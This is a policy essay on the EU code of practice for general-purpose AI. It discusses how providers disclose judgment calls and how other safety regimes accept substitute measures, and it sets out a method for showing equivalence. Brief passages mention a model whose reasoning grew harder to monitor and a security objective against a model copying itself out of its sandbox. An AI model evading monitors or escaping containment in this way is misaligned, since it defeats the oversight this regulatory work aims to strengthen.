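Even an honest Model Report with full test results can leave out the choices behind those results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers constantly make value judgments, such as when to stop testing, and present them as technical steps. Regulators cannot challenge these judgments if they do not recognise them.

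One example is the report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of its dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 40% if refusals count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. If a risk tier begins at 60%, the scoring rule alone determines whether the model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it, but Martino Lena objects that the report does not distinguish this choice from a technical one.

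Her second example comes from the same report. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). Better tests could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but not how much deterioration is tolerable. The third example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, the company's chief executive committed it to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that all these decisions may be defensible.

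The Code already covers more of this than she suggests. Providers must explain in their Model Reports how they scored their evaluations, which would include how they treated refusals. They must also describe how they decided to proceed, and the Code mentions less readable reasoning as something the AI Office may need to know about. The Code covers the Anthropic example least well, because a provider must explain why it chose its evaluators but not why it turned others away.

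Her objection is stronger for the decision records. A provider must keep track of its "key decisions", but the Code does not define "key", so the provider initially decides which decisions to record. Constantin reported that in June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI decided that an evaluation could continue after a monitoring alert. This turned out to be one of the year's most important decisions for the company's safety, but it may have seemed routine at the time.

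The Code also does not require providers to record why they stopped testing. For example, a team might give a model more and more computing time on a set of biology tasks, then stop when its score is 58% and still rising, just below the tier that begins at 60%. The Model Report could accurately give the score as 58%. In METR's template, by contrast, the company lets AI agents keep working until their performance starts to level off, or until the cost matches what a skilled person would charge for the same task. If a company commits to a rule like this before testing, a reader can compare the rule with the log and see whether the team stopped early.

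Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where providers have to make judgment calls. Each provider would report what it decided at each point and on what principle, but would remain free to make its own decisions. The Office could then compare providers and question those whose decisions consistently differ from the rest. She suggests adding this to the next revision of the Code.

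A comparison like this would be valuable with so few providers, but a complete taxonomy would be hard to write, and providers might fill it with stock phrases. The Office could start smaller by listing certain choices that always count as key decisions, since signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance. The list might include how the provider scored refusals, why each test stopped, which results it excluded, and who overruled an objection to release. The Office could discuss the list with providers in the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs and which, according to the European Commission, exists to make application of the Code coherent.

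### Cost and confidentiality

Companies can object that they already write enough documentation. Filling in forms takes staff time away from testing models, and Brundage's warning about box-ticking applies to lists of decisions as much as to numerical targets. OpenAI's July post calls for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". Under the Code, the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and small and medium-sized companies can write shorter Model Reports. The Commission also advertises a lower administrative burden as a reason to sign, so each new requirement would make signing less attractive.

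This is a good argument against long reports, but a weaker one against short records made at the time. An engineer can explain in two sentences why a test stopped if asked that day. A year later, the company may have to search old messages and interview people who have since left. The Code's recital about lost information concerns incidents, but the same reasoning applies to decisions.

Trade secrets are a reason to withhold records from the public but not from the AI Office, which has to follow the AI Act's confidentiality rules. Providers have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Office receives Model Reports without redactions, unless national security laws require them.

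Those rules cannot prevent every leak or theft. A detailed account of a filter's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past it, and an office that held such accounts from every leading developer would attract hackers. Providers can reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive material in their own files until the Office requests it. Staff may also write less candidly if they expect a regulator to read it, which is another reason to ask for a few specific facts instead of complete internal discussions.

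Under METR's template, a company describes and justifies each redaction in its published documents, keeps the full text for five years, and shows the removed passages to an independent expert, who comments on whether removing them was appropriate. Anthropic did something similar with a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, giving METR the redacted text and asking for its view. The public still has to trust the reviewer, but this arrangement would make it harder for a company to pass off an embarrassing result as a trade secret.

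## How do other safety regimes accept substitutes for recommended measures?

A company that replaces part of an AI code can keep records of its own measures and still not know what it has to prove with them. Regulators in other fields have had to settle this, and their rules differ on what a substitute is compared with, who must prove it is good enough, whether it needs approval before use, and which records the company must keep.

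### Workplace safety codes

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive issues codes of practice for employers with the consent of a government minister. Departing from a code is not an offence in itself. Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of an offence, but section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes an exception. If they show that an employer departed from a relevant provision of a code, the court must treat the matter covered by that provision as proved, unless it is satisfied that the employer complied with the law in some other way.

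Suppose a code recommends guard rails around the edge of a flat roof, and a builder gives its workers harnesses instead. After an accident, prosecutors show that the roof had no guard rails. The builder then has to satisfy the court that the harnesses were enough to meet its legal duty, but it doesn't have to show that harnesses are as good as guard rails. It didn't need permission to use them. Section 17 doesn't require it to keep records either, but without them the builder would find it hard to convince a court.

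Australian regulators compare the substitute with the code. According to WorkSafe ACT's *Codes of practice* page, businesses in the Australian Capital Territory may use another method if it provides an "equivalent or higher standard" of health and safety. SafeWork SA, the regulator in South Australia, also accepts a departure if the business can show that the recommended control is not reasonably practicable in its situation. This exception does not require equivalent safety, so a business that relies on it may legitimately end up less safe than if it had followed the code.

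Before 1 July 2026, prosecutors in New South Wales could use a departure from a code of practice only as evidence that a business had not done everything reasonably practicable. Since then, a new section 26A has required businesses either to follow the code or to manage the risk to a standard "equivalent to or higher than the standard required under the code" (quoted in Holding Redlich's *Codes of practice now mandatory in New South Wales*, 2026). Queensland has had a similar rule since 2018, according to Baker McKenzie's *NSW WHS Codes of Practice now legally binding on PCBUs* (2025).

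In *NSW Approved Safety Codes of Practice are now mandatory*, the law firm Mallesons warns that businesses may now be prosecuted purely for failing to comply with a code, and advises them to carry out a gap analysis. In places, Mallesons says that businesses that don't follow a code must meet a higher standard, although the section accepts an equal one.

The test in section 26A doesn't specify who must prove equivalence or how to compare two measures. A court could compare harnesses and guard rails by how often workers fall. But one of the codes covers psychosocial hazards such as bullying and excessive workloads, and what to count there is much less clear. A business that replaces a recommended way of preventing bullying has roughly the same problem as an AI company that replaces a recommended way of analysing risk.

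The codes in New South Wales at least make clear which departures a business has to justify. SafeWork NSW's *Codes of practice* page explains that "must" usually marks a legal duty, "should" marks a standard that a business can replace only with something as good or better, and "may" marks an option.

### Online safety codes

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search engines and services that carry users' posts to protect people from illegal content, and children from other harmful content. Ofcom, the regulator, publishes codes that recommend how to do this. Part 3 of the Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, gives these codes much more legal force than the EU Code has. Under section 49, a provider that takes all the relevant measures recommended for a duty counts as complying with that duty, which Ofcom calls a "safe harbour" in *Our approach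 to developing Codes measures*.

Under this protection, a provider that adopted a recommended measure still counts as complying even if the measure turns out to be too weak. The protection also discourages providers from experimenting, because a provider that uses an alternative loses the guarantee and has to show that it meets the duty.

When Ofcom assesses alternative measures, section 49 requires it to consider, besides their effect on safety, how far they extend across the relevant areas of the service, including algorithm design, content moderation and staff policies. Where appropriate, it must also consider whether they protect privacy and freedom of expression. For example, a website that deleted every post containing a suspicious word might remove a lot of illegal content but would have trouble showing that it had protected its users' freedom of expression.

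Section 23 specifies what a provider has to record when it uses alternatives:

- the applicable measures in the code that it has not taken;
- the alternatives it uses;
- how the alternatives amount to compliance with the duty;
- how it took account of freedom of expression and privacy.

For the main safety duties, the provider must also record whether it has alternatives in every area where the code recommends measures. Ofcom's *Record-Keeping and Review Guidance* (2026) adds to this record the date each alternative took effect. Providers should keep out-of-date versions of their records for at least three years, unless they have already given them to Ofcom, and review their compliance at least once a year. A provider that breaches the record-keeping duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

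Providers don't need approval before they use an alternative. Ofcom expects them to record an alternative "promptly after" they introduce it, so they can see how it performs before explaining why it is good enough. The Act requires some services to send Ofcom their risk assessments automatically, but not their records of alternatives.

### Alternative means of compliance in aviation

European aviation has binding rules and non-binding standards for meeting them, called acceptable means of compliance, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes. An airline that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the rules, according to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*. An airline that prefers another method loses this presumption and must first get approval from its national authority. In *What are alternative means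 of compliance (AltMoC)?*, EASA tells airlines that the burden of proof "rests fully with you".

The UK kept this EU rule when it left the Union, and its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) now applies it. Under the CAA's *ORO.GEN.120 Means of compliance*, an airline must submit a full description of its method, any changes to its manuals, and an assessment demonstrating that it meets the binding rules. Under the companion text, *AMC1 ORO.GEN.120(a) Means of compliance*, the airline should demonstrate this by documenting a risk assessment that shows a level of safety equivalent to that of the recommended method. The legal test is therefore whether the airline meets the binding rules, but the normal way to pass it is to show safety equivalent to that of the recommended method.

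The CAA's *ARO.GEN.120 Means of compliance* then requires the authority to examine the documents and, if it thinks this necessary, inspect the airline. An approval covers only the airline that applied, so a competitor that wants to use the same method must make its own case. National authorities must notify EASA of the alternatives they approve in areas such as flight operations and crew licensing. EASA publishes a list of these alternatives and, after consultation, can adopt one as its own recommended method, so the recommendations can improve as airlines find better methods.

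Prior approval can also use up officials' time on small matters. Transport Malta's *Alternative Means of Compliance (EASA IRs AltMoCs)* lists approved alternatives on familiarisation flights and publishing staff rosters. According to EASA, even adding a field to one of its standard forms may count as an alternative means of compliance.

### Payment-card security

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, sets security requirements for companies that handle card data. It is a private standard, and card companies and banks decide who has to comply. It treats companies that cannot meet a requirement differently from those that prefer to use another measure.

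A company that cannot meet a requirement, because of a genuine technical or business constraint, may use what the standard calls a compensating control. The control must

- match the intent and rigour of the requirement and provide a similar level of defence;
- go beyond what the standard already requires for the same item;
- address any extra risk that comes from not meeting the requirement;
- work now and in the future, since it cannot make up for a task that the company missed in the past.

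The second condition prevents double counting. Suppose a company sends administrators' passwords across its network unencrypted. It cannot compensate by making the passwords more complex, because the standard already requires complex passwords and complexity does not stop an eavesdropper from reading them. The company would have a better case if it could not fix a software flaw because the supplier had not released an update, and instead isolated the affected part of the network, limited which devices could reach it and monitored all the traffic.

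The standard includes a worksheet where the company documents the constraint, the control, the objective, any additional risk, how it tested the control and how it will maintain it. An assessor reviews all this every year.

A company that could meet a requirement but prefers its own method uses the customised approach. Most requirements include an objective for this purpose, and a company cannot customise those that don't. Its control must achieve the objective, and the council expects it to provide at least as much security as the original requirement. This test is slightly harder than the one for companies that cannot meet a requirement, which need only provide a "similar" defence.

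The company must analyse the risk, test its control and monitor how well it works. WithPCI's *A targeted risk analysis is performed for each PCI DSS requirement* states that senior managers must approve the documents and that the company must repeat the risk analysis at least every 12 months. The standard contains no tests for a control that a company invented, so the assessor must devise them. An assessor who helped design the control may not assess it. Assessors who check samples of a company's systems must choose the samples without the company's influence and change them from one assessment to the next.

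The June 2026 announcement *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* describes the customised approach as suitable only for companies with mature risk management. It warns that incomplete documents may leave an assessor unable to confirm that a control works. The standard doesn't require an assessor to approve either kind of control before a company starts using it, so a poor control could run for months before anyone independent reviews it.

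### Fire safety: a worked example

US federal fire safety rules go further and let engineers calculate whether a substitute is equivalent. The Fire Administration Authorization Act sets sprinklers throughout a building as the standard protection, but an agency can use other protection that offers an equivalent level of safety. *Sec. 102-80.105* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a qualified fire protection engineer to carry out the analysis. The engineer describes the building and its occupants, sets out reasonable worst-case fires, and considers, for example, how fast a fire would grow and how quickly people would react.

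The calculation, which appears in FindLaw's copy of section 102-80.115, uses two times. The time available for escape runs until conditions become too dangerous for people to survive in the rooms they occupy or on their way out. The time needed for escape runs until everyone has reached safety. The difference is the margin of safety:

margin of safety = time available − time needed

For typical offices and homes, the rule sets out how to calculate a target margin. Sprinklers throughout a building can be expected to prevent flashover (the point at which almost everything in a room ignites), keep the fire below 1 megawatt and stop flames from leaving the room where the fire started. The engineer works out how long a fire would take to pass each of these limits, then subtracts the time needed for evacuation from the shortest of the three times to get the target margin. An alternative is acceptable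 if its margin is at least as large.

The times in this example are invented. In an office without sprinklers, a fire would exceed 1 megawatt after 300 seconds, reach flashover after 360 seconds and spread beyond the room after 390 seconds. The shortest time is 300 seconds. People need 210 seconds to get out, so the target margin is 300 − 210 = 90 seconds.

The engineer then examines the escape route. Smoke from the same fire would make the corridor too dangerous after 240 seconds, which leaves a margin of only 30 seconds. The agency considers two improvements. A voice alarm connected to smoke detectors would get people moving sooner and reduce the time they need by 70 seconds. Self-closing doors would keep the corridor usable for 320 seconds but slow people down by 25 seconds.

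| Protection | Time available | Time needed | Margin | At least 90 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvements | 240 s | 210 s | 30 s | No |
| Voice alarm | 240 s | 140 s | 100 s | Yes |
| Self-closing doors | 320 s | 235 s | 85 s | No |
| Both | 320 s | 165 s | 155 s | Yes |

The alarm is acceptable even though it doesn't slow the fire or the smoke. The doors hold the smoke back for an extra 80 seconds, but they narrowly fail.

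A neighbouring section of the regulations complicates this result. Under section 102-80.110, an equivalent level of safety analysis must indicate that the building's safety systems provide at least as much time as people would have "available for escape" in a similar building that complies with the Act. Read literally, this compares only the time available, not the time needed. If the complying building provides 300 seconds, the alarm now fails with 240 seconds and the doors pass with 320. Only the two together pass both tests. The drafters may well have meant the margin here too, since the engineer also has to examine how long people need to reach safety. But two engineers who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether the alarm is equivalent.

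Comparing two margins has an advantage over estimating the danger directly, because some errors cancel out. If people take 15 seconds longer to react than the engineer assumed, with or without the voice alarm, the target margin falls to 75 seconds and the alarm's margin to 85, so the alarm still passes by 10 seconds. An error about the alarm itself doesn't cancel out. If the alarm saves 55 seconds instead of 70, its margin is 85 seconds against a target of 90, and it fails.

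The regulations also let the engineer compare the alternative directly with a fully sprinklered building. This comparison includes a safety factor, which would help with errors of this kind. As written, the test is whether the margin "plus an appropriate safety factor" is greater for the alternative, but adding the factor to the alternative's margin would make the test easier to pass. The drafters presumably meant that the alternative's margin must exceed the sprinklered building's by at least the safety factor. If neither method suits a building, the engineer can use another one that the head of the responsible agency has approved.

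The engineer must also examine how reliable each system is. If the voice alarm breaks down, the margin in the example falls back to 30 seconds. Sprinklers can fail too, so a fair comparison would include how often each system fails and how much time people would then have.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the substitute is compared with | Who must prove it | Approval before use? | Records |
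|---|---|---|---|---|
| British workplace codes | The legal duty | The employer, once prosecutors prove a departure from the code | No | None specified in section 17 |
| New South Wales workplace codes | The standard in the code | Not specified in the test itself | No | Regulator advises keeping risk assessments, reviews and resulting actions |
| UK online safety codes | The legal duty, with attention to coverage, free expression and privacy | The provider explains its compliance; Ofcom assesses it | No | Measures not taken, alternatives, reasons, dates and areas covered |
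| European aviation | The binding rules, normally through safety equal to the recommended method | The airline | Yes, from the aviation authority | Full description, changes to manuals, risk assessment |
| PCI DSS, compensating control | The requirement's intent, rigour and level of defence | The company, with yearly review by an assessor | No | Worksheet, including the constraint and test results |
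| PCI DSS, customised approach | The stated objective and the security the requirement provides | The company, with tests by an independent assessor | No | Controls matrix, risk analysis, test results, monitoring evidence |
| US federal fire safety | A building that complies through sprinklers | A qualified engineer | Only for analysis methods not set out in the rule | Analysis of the building, its occupants and worst-case fires |

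### What transfers to AI

PCI DSS is probably the closest model for AI security measures. It deals with adaptive attackers and changing technology, and it relies on tests and an assessor's judgment because no formula can predict thefts of card data. Its ban on double counting would work unchanged in an AI code. If a company replaced two-person approval of weight transfers with a cap on outgoing data that the code already required, it would remove one safeguard without adding another.

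An AI code could also borrow the distinction between companies that cannot follow a recommendation and those that prefer not to. A provider waiting for new security hardware needs a temporary control and a date for replacing that control. A provider that thinks it has a better method should have to show that the method works at least as well as the recommended measure, and can keep using it if it does.

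Non-signatories could use the Online Safety Act's format for the gap analysis that the Commission suggests to them. Its coverage test is especially useful because an AI company might replace a recommended filter with a better one on its chat service but overlook the interface through which other companies use the model. Its check for side effects is also useful because AI safeguards can block legitimate requests. However, AI providers should write the record before they introduce the alternative, whereas Ofcom's guidance has it written afterwards.

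Prior approval is harder to transfer to AI. Aviation authorities can ask an airline to wait while they study its proposal, but AI companies may need to change a safeguard within hours of discovering a way around it. Requiring approval for every change would delay urgent fixes and overload the AI Office with paperwork. Prior approval would make more sense for a short list of substitutions that could lead to irreversible harm, such as removing a main defence against the theft of model weights. The Office could also follow EASA in publishing the alternatives it accepts, provided it left out details that would help attackers.

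The escape-time calculation works for some security measures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cap on outgoing data means a thief would need 60 days to copy the weights, and the security team has stopped every staged theft within 12 days, which leaves a margin of 48 days. But the approval rule that the cap replaces either stops an insider or doesn't, so it gives the company no target in days to compare its margin with.

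Fire engineers know what a substitute for sprinklers must achieve because the regulations describe what sprinklers can be expected to do. The EU Code specifies the attackers that a provider's security must withstand, but not how much protection each recommended measure adds. A code that gave this information, even roughly, would make substitutes much easier to judge.

Other differences would remain even with better drafting. Fire engineers can use accepted models of how fires grow and smoke spreads, and check them against long experience of real fires. Aviation authorities have decades of accident records. AI developers mostly have neither accepted models nor long records. There isn't even an agreed unit, comparable to seconds in fire engineering, for measuring the risk of AI helping with biological weapons or of loss of control.

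Unlike a fire, an attacker would also look for the one door that someone has wedged open. The 48-day margin disappears as soon as a thief recruits or impersonates an administrator who can lift the cap.

AI regulators can accept substitutes before they have models as good as those of fire engineers. Engineers were still developing practical ways to estimate escape times around 1980, long after sprinklers had become common, and PCI assessors judge substitutes today without an equivalent calculation. But the weaker the evidence, the more the outcome depends on who has to prove the case. If nobody can show whether a new safeguard is as good as the recommended one, a company would lose under the aviation rules, which put the burden of proof on the applicant, but win under a rule that made the regulator prove the safeguard was worse.

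Putting the burden of proof on the company is the safer default, since the company chose to depart from the code and has the best access to the evidence. But this also protects recommended measures that may never have been tested. A company can partly avoid this problem by running its new safeguard alongside the recommended one for a few months and testing both under the same conditions before switching either off.

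## How can an AI company show that its own measure is equivalent?

Under the EU Code, what a company must show depends on what it wants to replace. The Code does not require it to run its new safeguard alongside the recommended one. If the company replaces a security measure, it must show that the substitute achieves a stated objective. If it divides responsibility for risk among its managers in its own way, it must defend that arrangement or adopt one that the Code presumes sufficient. It can also skip some checks on a new model that is no more dangerous than an older one. The Code has no substitution procedure for most other recommendations. A company that has not signed must build its case from the beginning.

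### Security objectives and listed measures

Appendix 4 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues contains 25 security objectives, each paired with measures for achieving it. Measure 6.2 lets a signatory deviate from the listed measures, for example because of how its digital infrastructure works, if its alternatives achieve the same objectives. Unlike a company that uses a compensating control under PCI DSS, the signatory doesn't have to prove that it was unable to do what the Code recommends. But it cannot replace the objectives themselves. These are five of the pairs:

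| Objective | Listed measure | What a substitute would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk of social engineering | Filter emails for phishing attempts | Make employees harder to trick |
| Account for all stored copies of the weights | Keep a secure register of every device and location that holds them | Locate every copy |
| Prevent unauthorised access to the weights in transport and storage | Encrypt them to at least 256-bit strength, with the keys on a dedicated chip | Stop anyone who copies the weights from reading them |
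| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Isolate the model in a sandbox | Stop the model's attempts to get out |
| Validate the measures against insiders | Test employees' integrity periodically | Find out whether those measures work |

Seven of the 25 objectives call for the "prevention" of something and eight for a "reduction". Taken literally, the prevention objectives are impossible to meet, whether with the listed measure or a substitute, because no control stops every attack. Almost any measure could meet the reduction objectives, since even a poster about phishing probably reduces the risk a little.

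A signatory specifies the attackers it must withstand in its Security Goal, which makes both kinds of objective usable. For example, an alternative to email filtering should hold up against ten professionals who can spend months writing convincing messages, so a poster would not be enough. In its Model Report, the signatory must justify each alternative and describe how its security measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance, such as the research organisation RAND's report on securing model weights.

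Some listed measures leave room for judgment. The Code recommends confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, only "as appropriate", so a signatory with a good reason not to use it has not deviated. Other measures are exact. The Code names the kind of secure hardware that should hold encryption keys, so a signatory that uses another kind has deviated and has to explain its choice, even if its hardware is better.

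A signatory does not need the AI Office's approval before using a substitute. The Office normally receives the justification with the Model Report, around the time of release.

### Other routes in the Code

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who oversees the management of systemic risk, who manages the risk, who monitors that work, and who assures the board that it is adequate. The Code describes one way to do this. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or product development manage the risks their work creates. A separate executive does the monitoring, and someone such as the head of internal audit provides the assurance. If a signatory adopts the whole arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, the Code presumes that it has fulfilled the measure.

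A signatory that changes one part loses the presumption but has not broken the Code. Suppose it assigns the monitoring to a panel of outside experts. The panel would be more independent of the research team than an executive is, but if it meets once a month, it may hear about a problem weeks late. The signatory would have to show that its arrangement provides both enough independence and enough access to information.

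The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret these duties and describes Measure 8.1 as the one that most needs clarification. It analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, notes how the measure reflects best practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. A signatory with an unusual arrangement could explain each difference from the checklist. Companies may, however, find it easier to copy the checklist than to defend a better arrangement.

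Appendix 2 applies the idea of equivalence to whole models. For a given systemic risk, a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if

- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error;
- it knows of no difference between the models, for example in their tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

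The signatory then needs no outside evaluators for that risk. It can also skip the six-monthly updates to the Model Report if the comparison holds for every risk it has identified.

If a provider releases a smaller, cheaper version of its main model that does worse on biology benchmarks and has the same tools and filters, another round of outside tests would probably add little. But if the provider also lets the small version operate laboratory equipment, which the main model had no access to, the low scores are no longer enough reason to skip those tests.

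The comparison also depends on the reference model. A model released since the Code appeared can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full risk assessment, but an earlier model does not need one. A provider could therefore compare its new model with one that nobody has assessed under the Code, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable. This matters less over time, because models from before July 2025 are now far behind the best, and a new model that scores no higher than they do is probably not among the most dangerous.

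A provider might also compare each model with the one before it. If every model is 2% more capable than the last and still counts as similar, then after ten steps the newest model will be about 22% more capable than the first (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). The Code seems to prevent this, though not explicitly, because a model that skipped parts of the assessment under Appendix 2 has arguably not completed the full assessment required of a newer reference model.

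If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. During that time, unless its other duties require it to act sooner, the signatory can keep the newer model in use based on a comparison that no longer holds.

Recital (f), on "equal or superior" outcomes, provides no procedure of this kind, but other parts of the chapter give new methods some support. Many measures require only something "appropriate", and the glossary allows for innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. A provider that invents a better way to monitor its model after release therefore follows the Code, as long as it records its reasons for relying on the new method. The recital is more useful to a provider whose method is cheaper than the usual one but no better. Such a method does not obviously go beyond the state of the art, but the recital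 says that signatories should recognise it as an advance.

### A gap analysis in seven steps

A company that has not signed the Code cannot rely on these procedures. The EU AI Act requires it to show that its own means of compliance are adequate, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest a gap analysis as one way to explain them. The Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. It also tells non-signatories to submit their compliance reports through a secure EU platform.

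A list of differences from the Code would not tell the AI Office whether a provider's own measures were any good. To make a case for equivalence, the provider could take seven steps for each measure it replaces:

1. List the measure in the Code's own words, with the date of the version. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the wording may change.
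2. State the measure's objective. Appendix 4 supplies one for each security measure. Elsewhere, the provider usually has to infer the objective from the text and give its reasons.
3. Describe the substitute, including what it covers, when it started and who can switch it off.
4. Name the threat, meaning the people, models or accidents that the recommended measure guards against.
5. Give evidence that the substitute works against this threat.
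6. State what remains uncovered and what else the provider does about it.
7. Say what would reopen the question, specifically enough for an outsider to recognise it.

Someone who did not choose the substitute should carry out the first two steps before any tests begin. This is because an engineer who has just bought a security system, for example, will tend to conclude that the objective is whatever that system does well.

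Writing the analysis early also saves time if the regulator asks questions. Signatories could follow the same steps to justify a substitute security measure in a Model Report.

### Replacing a policy on removable media

One of the measures in Appendix 4 is to have "policies regarding the use of removable media", such as memory sticks and external drives. Suppose a provider has 1,200 laptops and no such policy. On 1,140 of them it has disconnected the data lines in the USB ports, so the ports can charge the laptop but cannot read a memory stick. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.)

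The listed measure requires only a policy regarding removable media, so even a policy that allowed everyone to use any device would satisfy it. Comparing the blocked ports with the measure would therefore prove very little, and the provider has to compare them with the objective instead.

The objective is to reduce the risk of "malware infection and malicious use of portable devices". Malware can enter on a device, and an employee can use one to steal files. "Malware infection" could also include infected emails, but a policy on removable media would not cover those. It would therefore be unfair to expect the blocked ports to stop them, and the provider should not count its email filter towards this objective.

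In describing the substitute, the provider has to mention the other 60 laptops, which belong to engineers who need working USB ports to install software on test equipment. It should also specify who can reverse the change, which in this case requires opening the laptop and breaking a seal. The provider cannot count the software that monitors its laptops for suspicious activity toward the substitute, because Appendix 4 already lists that as a measure for all devices, and PCI DSS forbids this kind of double counting.

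The threats follow from the Security Goal and from ordinary carelessness:

| Threat | Written policy | Blocked ports |
|---|---|---|
| An employee plugs in a memory stick found in the car park | Helps if the employee remembers the policy | Stop it |
| A bribed employee copies files to an external drive | Does little, because a thief will ignore it | Stop it |
| A charging cable contains a hidden chip that types commands | Does little unless it mentions cables | Stop it |
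| A contractor connects an infected drive to one of the 60 unblocked laptops | Helps if the contractor knows the policy | Do nothing |
| An employee sends files to a phone by Bluetooth | Helps only if it covers phones | Do nothing |

On the 1,140 laptops, blocked ports clearly protect against thieves better than a policy would. They don't protect the other 60, where a policy would at least tell people what they may connect.

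A technician could test the block by trying several kinds of device on a random sample of the blocked laptops. If all 60 laptops in the sample reject the devices, up to about 5% of the blocked laptops might still accept them, by the rule of three. But if each test takes five minutes, one person could check all 1,140 laptops in 95 hours, so the provider would not need an estimate. AI safeguards are rarely this easy to test, because nobody can list every possible attack the way the provider can list its laptops.

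The substitute still doesn't cover Bluetooth or the 60 unblocked laptops. The provider could disable Bluetooth file transfers and keep those laptops off the network that holds the model weights. It could also agree to reassess the substitute if it buys a different type of laptop, has more than 60 exceptions, or finds in a log that a storage device has connected to a blocked laptop. None of these events would necessarily undermine the case for releasing the model, so the Code might not require an updated Model Report. The provider should therefore name someone to carry out the reassessment if one of these events occurs.

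The company will also have to tell the 60 engineers which devices they may connect. Once it has written this down, it has a policy on the use of removable media and no longer deviates from the Code. A company that works through the steps honestly may often end up keeping a reduced form of the recommended measure alongside its own. This is easier to defend than claiming that its own measure fully replaces the recommended one.

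### Replacing outside evaluators with internal testing

Appendix 3.5 normally requires signatories to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. Suppose a provider wants to rely on its own staff alone because it fears leaks and thinks outsiders know too little about its model. To compensate, it triples the size of its internal team.

A provider that has signed the Code cannot substitute its own testing for outside evaluation. The Code excuses a signatory from outside evaluation only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or if the signatory searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. One way to search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the signatory must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, however much testing its own staff have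 done.

A non-signatory has more freedom, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it. It would still have to explain in its gap analysis why internal testing is good enough. Stating the objective is the hardest step, because Appendix 3.5 does not give one.

The provider might say that the objective is to find dangerous capabilities before release. A large internal team could well do this better than a few visitors. But other provisions suggest that the drafters wanted more than skill:

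- The evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, and they must be free from its control in reaching their conclusions.
- The provider may not store or analyse their test runs without their express permission.
- The evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings.

These provisions would make little sense if only skill mattered. Appendix 4 recommends outside reviews to validate a provider's security measures "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a provider with excellent security staff can argue that it does not need them, but Appendix 3.5 contains no such condition.

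It would be fairer to define the objective as having people who do not depend on the provider test the model and reach their own conclusions. The provider's employees cannot meet that objective, however skilled they are. The provider could object that this definition decides the question in advance. It might argue that independence is valuable only because it leads to better findings, so the AI Office should compare the findings.

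The provider could collect evidence for this argument by hiding 20 weaknesses in copies of a model and asking both teams to look for them. Suppose the internal team finds 18 (missing 10%) and the outsiders find 14 (missing 30%). The Code requires both teams, so the provider should compare the two together with a larger internal team alone. If the two teams' misses are unrelated, together they will miss 3% of the weaknesses (0.1 × 0.3). The larger internal team would have to cut its misses from 10% to 3% to do as well.

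If the outsiders miss everything that the internal team misses, they add nothing. The overlap is probably only partial. The provider could check whether the outsiders found the two weaknesses that its own team missed, although two cases are far too few to establish how much the teams' misses overlap. An outside team with different methods can be worth having even if it is less skilled, but one that reruns the provider's own benchmarks may add very little.

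A test with planted weaknesses also doesn't show whether the team can withstand pressure, which is the main threat to its independence. Finding a real weakness a week before release may cost the provider a great deal of money, and a manager may try to persuade the team that an alarming result was a fluke. The provider can reduce this pressure by having the team report to the board, keeping pay separate from release dates, and letting the team send its results directly to the AI Office. It could cite earlier releases that the team delayed as evidence of the team's independence. But employees know that the provider could still dissolve the team next year.

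In an honest gap analysis, the provider would therefore claim that internal testing replaces the outsiders' skills but admit that it does not replace their independence. The provider could narrow the gap by letting outsiders choose some of the tests and watch its staff run them on its premises. Its fear of leaks is a reason to select evaluators carefully, and the Code already requires evaluators to have information security protocols and to protect any confidential information they need to access.

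The provider has a better argument for a temporary exception. The European Commission accepts that outside evaluators are still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent at first. It plans to take this into account in enforcement, and the AI Office may set out a common approach. A provider could present internal testing as an interim measure, apply a larger safety margin, and commit to reviewing the exception as soon as a qualified evaluator becomes available.

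### What a comparison of documents can establish

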